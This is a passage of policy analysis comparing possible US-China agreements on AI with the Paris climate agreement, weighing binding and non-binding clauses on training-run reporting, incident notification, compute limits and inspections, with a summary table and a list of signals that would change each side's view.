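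Some campaigners want a much stronger duty. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would require each party to report certain training runs before they begin. The report would include all the training code, and international staff would have supervised access to the data, whereas the Paris Agreement requires nothing comparable of power companies.

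The United States and China could agree that each "shall" use their new AI channel to report serious incidents it knows about, though they would still have to define "serious". The Cold War notification agreements are a precedent for a president making such a commitment without Congress's approval, and China agreed in 2009 to notify Russia of ballistic missile launches.

**Limit.** A duty to stay below a common limit fails both parts of the test, and China might worry that such a limit would preserve the American lead. Negotiators could copy the Paris Agreement and say that each country "should" stay below a limit it sets itself. But a country that kept to a strict limit while its rival ignored one would risk falling behind, so both would have reason to set limits too high to constrain them. An agreement made without a vote in Congress would probably have no clause on limits.

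A binding limit on computing power would be easier to write than one on capability. Scholefield and colleagues noted in 2025 that researchers did not know how to make tests of AI systems valid, reliable and comprehensive. An inspector could not easily enforce a capability limit if the two countries measured capability differently.

The Paris Agreement requires experts to review each country's reports, but they do not search its factories. Inspectors for an AI agreement would need a legal right to enter private American data centres, and Congress passed a law to provide such a right for chemical weapons inspections. An AI agreement made without Congress would therefore also lack an inspection clause. China would probably resist inspections more strongly than the United States, for fear of losing secrets. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a forum post on a different treaty proposal, argues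 that such plans make unrealistic assumptions about how one-party systems like China's work.

| Clause | Procedural? | Supported by existing US law? | Main Chinese concern | Without a vote in Congress | In a reciprocal treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National plan | Yes | Yes | Little, if China writes its own | "shall" | "shall" |
| Training runs | Yes | Only for what the government knows | Unequal disclosure and outside scrutiny | "should" | "shall" |
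| Incidents | Yes | Only for what the government knows | What counts as serious | "shall", for known incidents | "shall" |
| Limit | No | No | Preserving the American lead | Absent | "shall", with one limit for both |
| Inspectors | Only in part | No | Loss of secrets | Absent | "shall", with protection for secrets |

Without approval from Congress, the agreement would be weaker than the Paris Agreement, which at least requires states to report and accept expert review. A reciprocal treaty could make all five duties binding, including the limit. The clauses on the limit and inspections depend on each other, since neither country would trust an unchecked limit, and inspectors would have little to enforce without one.

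An AI agreement would follow the Paris pattern if Congress required companies to report their training runs but would not approve a limit. A president could then accept "shall" for the first three clauses and "should" for a limit that each country set for itself. Outside experts might review the reports without entering data centres.

### What would change each side's mind?

Supporters of political commitments should watch how the two governments use the incident channel. If one government learned of a serious incident from the press instead of from the other, these supporters would have a reason to want a binding duty. If both governments shared embarrassing information promptly, treaty advocates would have to accept that promises can work, at least for incidents.

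The case for a Paris-type AI agreement depends on countries setting limits that constrain their developers. Supporters should conclude that repeated pledges are not raising ambition if the first national plans only permit what companies already intended to do and the next round is no stricter. Critics should reconsider if a country tightens its limit and its rival follows without being legally required to.

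People who want binding limits expect rivals to exploit restraint. They would have to reconsider if one country slowed its developers for a year or two and its rival did not try to overtake it. They should also change their plan if developers could build dangerous systems using so little computing power that inspectors could not detect them.

If China let American inspectors run a trial at one of its large data centres, that would be good reason to abandon the view that it would never accept a verified limit. What senators ask for in return for their support would help show whether New START is a good guide to the Senate. If most senators opposed even a reciprocal treaty with inspections and protection for company secrets, the obstacle would be making a deal with China at all, and replacing "shall" with "should" would not remove it.
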